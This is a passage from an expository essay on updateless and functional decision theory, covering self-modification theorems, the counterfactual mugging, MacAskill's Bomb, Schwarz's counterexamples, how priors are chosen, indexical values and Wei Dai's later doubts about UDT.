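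In their model, some acts are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to give certain responses to certain observations. Each such act has a twin that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also just pretend to. The effective policy eff(π) replaces every self-modifying act in a policy π with its twin and includes the forced responses as part of the policy. It produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification.

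The theorem for UDT1.1 assumes only policy fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy π is then no better than its effective policy, eff(π), so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict.

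UDT1 is a better candidate because it chooses one response at a time, but it may want to rewrite itself into UDT1.1 if it could get stuck as in the $10-or-$20 problem. A second theorem shows that the agent has no reason to modify itself if, whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The paper acknowledges that the result depends mostly on this assumption.

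Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that give the agent's reasoning about itself a larger part.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| limited self-modification | each self-modifying act changes one other response, and the new response isn't self-modifying |
| fine-grained fairness | forcing a response is worth the same as taking the harmless twin and giving that response anyway |
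| knowledge of the decision procedure | the agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know what it will choose |
| action coordination | it is certain that the response it judges best on its own also belongs to the best pair of responses |
| faith in joint argmax | it expects "whatever response the calculation picks" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name |

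Suppose the agent considers forcing itself to say B tomorrow. By fairness, this is worth no more than giving the best answer it could name today. By faith in joint argmax, naming that answer is worth no more than leaving the choice to the calculation that finds the best pair. By action coordination and its knowledge of its own procedure, the agent will in effect do that calculation tomorrow anyway. So it gains nothing by forcing itself.

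This agent trusts a later choice that it can't predict, but the faith assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to form accurate expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues hope to relax the limit on self-modification, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, since no agent can learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. Demski and Soto tried to build a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe the result as "not a very good one", and it produced no theorem of this kind.

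All these theorems assume some kind of fairness, so none of them covers the problems that led Dai to UDT2. If a UDT1.1 agent needs more than $10^{100}$ steps to rank its policies, Omega's simulation runs out of time and box B stays empty. The agent would do better to turn itself at once into a program that takes one box. Policy fairness rules out this gain, because a slow one-boxer and a quick one have the same effective policy.

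## Is it rational to follow the best policy when doing so costs you now?

An agent that can bind itself before a problem begins often has a causal reason to do so. UDT and FDT recommend the same behaviour to an agent that never bound itself and gains nothing by it now. For the counterfactual mugging, the argument has three premises:

1. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has the higher expected utility, $4,950 against nothing.
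2. An agent that could bind itself to this policy before the toss ought to do so, even at a price of up to $4,950.
3. If an agent ought to have bound itself to an act, it ought to perform the act when the time comes, bound or not.

So an agent that has seen tails ought to hand over the $100.

CDT and EDT agents can accept the first two premises. *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent about the mugging, because their agents refuse to pay Omega after tails but would see the value of agreeing to pay beforehand. Critics of updateless theories reject the third premise. An agent that binds itself before the toss causes Omega to expect payment, which may win it $10,000, but paying after tails does not cause that expectation. Critics can therefore grant that it is good to be an agent that pays and still deny that paying is rational.

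### From a good disposition to a rational act

One could support the third premise with the principle that an agent that can rationally choose a plan can also rationally carry it out. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz examines this principle for agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between choices. The restricted principle counts against the CDT buyer who pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer of boxes. But it doesn't apply to the mugging or the transparent boxes, where the agent learns how the coin fell or what the box holds. Without the restriction, the principle does little more than restate the third premise.

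Demski defends the premise differently in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts. MacAskill, who wrote the critique, allows them to conflict. His "global CDT" evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else, each by its own expected effects. Defecting against a copy is then the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, since other people may notice her character or give her more chances to cooperate. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate defines winning but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate.

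Nobody can follow both pieces of advice, since a person disposed to cooperate will cooperate. MacAskill accepts this and says that such a person's act is irrational but comes from a rational disposition. Demski replies that we can also evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input. If changing that output also changes what the predictor's copy of the algorithm does, global CDT itself favours the output that FDT recommends. So evaluating everything doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent still has to know which evaluation to act on.

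### A visible bomb

MacAskill's Bomb is the best-known counterexample to the third premise. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

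MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but not whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw an empty Left box, FDT has no reason to recommend taking the box with the bomb, because the forecast depends on what the agent does when there is no bomb. The July 2026 post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw the bomb.

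Let L be the value in dollars that the agent puts on its life. If it takes Left whenever Left is empty, its two possible responses to a bomb are worth

$$\text{would take Left: } -10^{-24}L\qquad \text{would take Right: } -100\,(1-10^{-24})\approx -100$$

Taking Left is the better policy unless L is more than about $10^{26}$ dollars. If L is $10 million, that policy costs the agent $10^{-17}$ dollars on average. But once the agent has seen the bomb, Left costs L and Right costs $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left.

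MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome to choose the act with the highest utility. He answers the objection that we are never completely certain by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

Demski compares the complaint to a gambler taking a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, losing, and then calling the bet irrational. But the gambler's money is gone, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still take the other box. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, gave a closer comparison. A predictor offers an agent $2 against its $1 on a fair coin. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, a losing agent should keep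 its dollar. An agent that would do so never collects when it wins, so the bet is worth nothing to it. An agent that would pay expects to gain $0.50.

Here the loser can still refuse, and most people would say it should pay, but perhaps only because accepting a bet is a kind of promise. Other commenters offered Parfit's hitchhiker as a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs, but it has a similar problem, since gratitude is a reason to pay the driver. They also mentioned a person who always declines to say whether she has committed a crime, even when innocent, so that her silence won't give her away when she is guilty. None of these examples isolates the third premise as cleanly as Bomb does.

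Demski also thinks a decision problem should come with a "construction", a reliable way of putting agents into it. We can then judge an agent by how it does across all the cases the construction produces. In Bomb, an agent that would take Left nearly always finds Left empty. The two sides misunderstand each other because they see different problems. For CDT and EDT, Bomb is the same problem as an ordinary choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, while for an updateless theory, the way the agent came to face the bomb makes it a different problem. But an agent can know exactly how it came to face the bomb and still ask why the other ways things could have gone should count now.

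The bomb case may seem horrifying partly because people handle tiny probabilities badly. One commenter imagined a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. He expected most people not to press it, although they take far greater risks for less money. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and one of taking Right costs $99. An FDT agent therefore takes Left even when it sees the fine there, paying $1,000 instead of $100. That choice is easier to accept than burning to death, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

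If the predictor forecasts by simulating an agent that sees a bomb, then an agent that sees a bomb might be the simulation. As in Newcomb's problem, even a causal theorist might then recommend Left, the updateless choice, to an agent that cares about its real counterpart. An agent that cares only about itself would still take Right, because Right saves its life if it is real and makes no difference to it if it is a simulation.

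*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) emphasises that the agent's choice and the forecast depend on the same decision procedure. This dependence determines what FDT recommends. But in MacAskill's own Bomb case the predictor simulates the agent, and he disputes whether such dependence should matter to an agent that can see the bomb.

### Schwarz's cases

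Schwarz thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations" when much less is at stake. In his example, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it quiet by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail the man again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it.

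If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy when the blackmailer's error rate is below about one in a million. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends refusal using an error rate of one in a googol ($10^{100}$). Heighn argues that the victim's decision is made first in the blackmailer's head, when she predicts it, and that the question is which decision theory one would want to run, knowing that one might face such blackmail. Schwarz would say that this question is about which disposition to have. Another defender of FDT pointed out to him that it recommends paying if the blackmailer threatens enough people regardless of what they would do. Schwarz agreed, but he needed only one case in which she is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

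Schwarz has another explanation of why refusing can seem sensible. A proud man might prefer ruin to giving in. If blackmailers know this, they will leave him alone, and if someone threatens him anyway, CDT recommends that he refuse. The same approach works for the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In Schwarz's version, both players go to prison for five years if both confess and for one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If a player minds her copy's years in prison as much as her own, she counts two years in total when both stay silent and ten otherwise, so silence is never worse and may be better. Schwarz thinks evolution could have given us such preferences, and that a successful agent for a world like ours would be a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations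 practically never arise.

This weakens the evidence from intuition, since people who feel that one should refuse blackmail may simply be proud. It doesn't give a selfish agent any reason to refuse, and Schwarz doesn't think there is one. But changing an agent's preferences won't always help. A commenter on his post asked about aircraft with three autopilots, and Schwarz adapted the example to three human pilots whose plane obeys a majority vote. The pilots have the same data, but there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case they should divert to the nearest airport. One pilot's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something has gone wrong, so CDT seems to recommend voting to divert. If all three pilots do this, they divert every flight. Schwarz found this "perplexing" and noted that such a case would be fairly easy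 to set up. The pilots already want the same thing, so making them care more about each other wouldn't change their votes.

The same commenter devised a version of the transparent boxes with small sums, so that the million dollars doesn't distract us. As Schwarz retells it, Alice gave Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. FDT recommends returning the $9, since that leaves Fred with $11 instead of $10. But Fred already has the $20, and many people will find it obvious that he should keep it.

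In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man must decide whether to have a child, which would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 80 and never having existed 0. Let s be the probability that he would never have existed if FDT recommended not procreating. Under FDT, procreating is worth 80 and not procreating is worth 100(1 − s), so FDT recommends procreating if s is above 20%. A CDT agent in his place has no child and gets 100.

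One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent, because the father didn't face the same problem unless his own existence depended on the choice in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man only needs some reason to believe his father faced the same problem. A better objection is that the two agents being compared face different problems. The CDT agent's father follows FDT, so the CDT agent benefits from a sacrifice it wouldn't make itself. If each agent's father had followed the agent's own theory, CDT agents would seldom exist. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't give this man a reason to have a child, because he already exists.

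### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. David Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a million dollars to take, which amounts to saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, one-boxers' wealth is no more surprising than it would be if the predictor paid people for any other mistake she expected them to make.

Updateless theorists use the same argument against EDT when the boxes are transparent, because agents that would leave the $1,000 behind win far more on average. An evidential theorist must reply much as Lewis did, that anyone who sees a full box gets more by taking both.

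| Whom the comparison treats as equals | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, box B full |
|---|---|---|
| agents whose boxes have the same contents (CDT) | two boxes, by $1,000 | two boxes, by $1,000 |
| agents that have seen the same things (EDT) | one box, $990,000 to $11,000 | two boxes, by $1,000 |
| all agents that enter the problem (updateless theories) | one box, $990,000 to $11,000 | one box, $990,010 to $11,000 |

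All the figures are correct, and each theory does best by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this stalemate by claiming that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. But Schwarz points out that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't influence. He knows of no definition of fairness that supporters of other theories would have reason to accept and under which FDT always does best.

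Causal theorists support the first row with principles of their own. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states one of them, that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz restates Nozick's argument from better information as the advice of a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Updateless theorists reject that argument's premise, as we saw with the transparent boxes. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports the rule about identifiable alternatives for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. This is a problem for causal theorists because CDT appears to violate the sequential version.

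Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, so it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill replies that this argument concerns which decision procedure is best to have, which depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. In the actual world, he would want her to rely mostly on rules of thumb, because nobody can constantly calculate expected utilities.

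Demski thinks there is still an asymmetry, because CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for future problems would often pick FDT over their own theories, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is a fair criticism of CDT's stability, but it overstates how much a CDT agent would endorse FDT. A CDT agent that rewrites itself still ignores its connection to forecasts already made. It would therefore choose a successor that pays in some future muggings, but not one that takes the bomb because of what a long-dead predictor forecast.

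There are also populations in which updateless agents win less. Suppose a fraction c of agents follow CDT and the rest follow UDT, nobody can tell them apart, and they meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs used earlier, the UDT agents average 2 − 2c if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate if c is below one half. The averages are then

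$$\text{UDT: } 2-2c\qquad \text{CDT: } 3(1-c)+c=3-2c$$

If 10% of the population follow CDT, UDT agents get 1.8 and CDT agents get 2.8. A UDT agent can't gain by switching to defection, because the other UDT agents would reason the same way and switch too. The CDT agents do better because others mistake them for copies. But one-boxers argue against CDT by comparing average winnings, and by that standard the CDT agents have chosen better than the UDT agents.

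### Which earlier beliefs count?

Demski judges FDT by expected utility under the prior for the given problem. MacAskill objected with the example of an agent choosing a sandwich. It used to think it preferred avocado to hummus, but it has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by the prior, the agent should choose avocado. Demski replied that the prior is for ranking policies, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "take avocado whatever happens". This is the same point as in the umbrella example, and it answers the objection.

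The harder question is where the prior comes from. A textbook problem specifies one, but a person who finds a bomb in a box has to come up with her own. One commenter thought it more likely that the agent was misinformed about the predictor than that the predictor had made such a rare mistake. Let r be the agent's prior probability that Left would contain a bomb whatever the forecast. Taking Left then costs rL on average, and taking Right costs $100. If L is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if r is below one in 100,000. Few people should be that sure of a story about a nearly perfect predictor, so under UDT most of us should take Right. An updateless theorist can fairly use this to explain our reaction to Bomb, but it doesn't help an agent whose prior matches MacAskill's description.

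It is also unclear how far back the prior should go. If an agent uses its prior from yesterday, it will ignore forecasts made last week. If it uses one from far enough back, it won't know who it is or what it will care about. Suppose its earliest self thought it equally likely to end up loving music or mathematics. That self might have wanted the agent to give up some concerts if it came to love music, in exchange for large benefits if it came to love mathematics. The agent now knows that it loves music, so honouring this bargain would mean giving up concerts for the sake of mathematics, which it doesn't value.

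The prior may also leave out possibilities that the agent hadn't thought of. An agent might adopt a policy of paying Omega and only later hear of No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused. A strictly updateless agent keeps paying, because its original prior gave No-mega no weight. Under a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, the agent adds No-mega to its prior, with the probability No-mega would have had at the start, and ranks its policies again. It then refuses Omega if No-mega is likely enough, but it still doesn't update on the fact that Omega turned up rather than No-mega.

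This treats thinking of a possibility differently from learning whether it is true, which seems reasonable for an agent that can't think of everything in advance. But the agent has to guess, without using what it has learned since, what probability its earlier self would have given to a possibility it had never thought of. An opponent could also exploit an open-minded agent by describing possibilities that would lead it to abandon a commitment the opponent finds inconvenient.

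### Paying for a self that doesn't exist

Unlike the hitchhiker, a person who pays Omega after tails could benefit only a version of herself in a world that doesn't exist. Telling her that paying does better on average is circular, because the average includes the heads outcome, and she is asking why that outcome should still count.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that we study decision theory to guide future choices. When we think about the mugging in general, heads and tails are both possible, so we should recommend the rule that does better across both. This is a good reason to adopt the rule now, but it is less clear why it should persuade someone who had never considered such a case before Omega asked her for money.

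The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is meant to give someone who cares only about the actual world a reason to follow the best policy. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 in the actual world, and one that always refuses gains nothing. But an agent doesn't need to be updateless to pay. If it sees tails and takes its response as evidence of how it would have responded to heads, EDT recommends paying because the agent itself can expect to gain. The case therefore supports taking account of what one would have done, but it doesn't show that an agent should make sacrifices for a world it has ruled out.

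A selfish person may stop wanting to follow the policy she preferred beforehand, even when both of her future selves are real. Suppose she is about to be copied and expects an equal chance of waking up as either person. She can arrange for one to lose $10 so that the other gains $100. Before the copying, the deal is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 to her. If she wakes up as the one who loses and cares only about the person she now is, it is worth −$10.

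Philosophers call such values indexical, because they depend on who "I" refers to. Dai's theory cannot represent them, since its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and does not mark which person is the agent. It can value one copy more than another, but it must fix those weights in advance. A selfish agent could adopt UDT by agreeing to value the sum of what all its possible selves want, and before the copying it would often have reason to do so. It would then no longer be selfish in the original sense. Someone designing an AI could avoid the problem by giving it no indexical values, but most humans seem to have them already.

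### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He had at first thought it a clear advance, because one idea seemed to deal with Newcomb's problem, cooperation between copies, the counterfactual mugging and questions about an observer's place in the world. But the problems it left open were harder to solve than he had expected, and he came to think its main lesson was that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

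Dai put indexical values at the top of his list of problems. He also included the population in which CDT agents do better than UDT agents, commitment races, and the lack of a definition of logical counterfactuals. Another problem was that UDT assumes an agent can reason about its own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how we should work out which other decisions are linked to ours. Dai had largely stopped working on decision theory by then. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, replied that her research had made progress on several of these problems and supported the intuitions behind UDT, though not any existing formal version. Dai remained sceptical because new approaches to philosophical problems often look close to success until further difficulties appear.

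The wider argument continued in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which opens its case against FDT with the complaint that the rationalist community around LessWrong often makes philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. Others have suggested that the two sides mostly disagree about the word "rational", since they can agree on which policy is best beforehand and which act is best afterwards. Dai rejects this. He says that humans do seem to have indexical values, but that telling them to use CDT is unsatisfactory because anyone who could modify herself would have an incentive to give up both CDT and those values.
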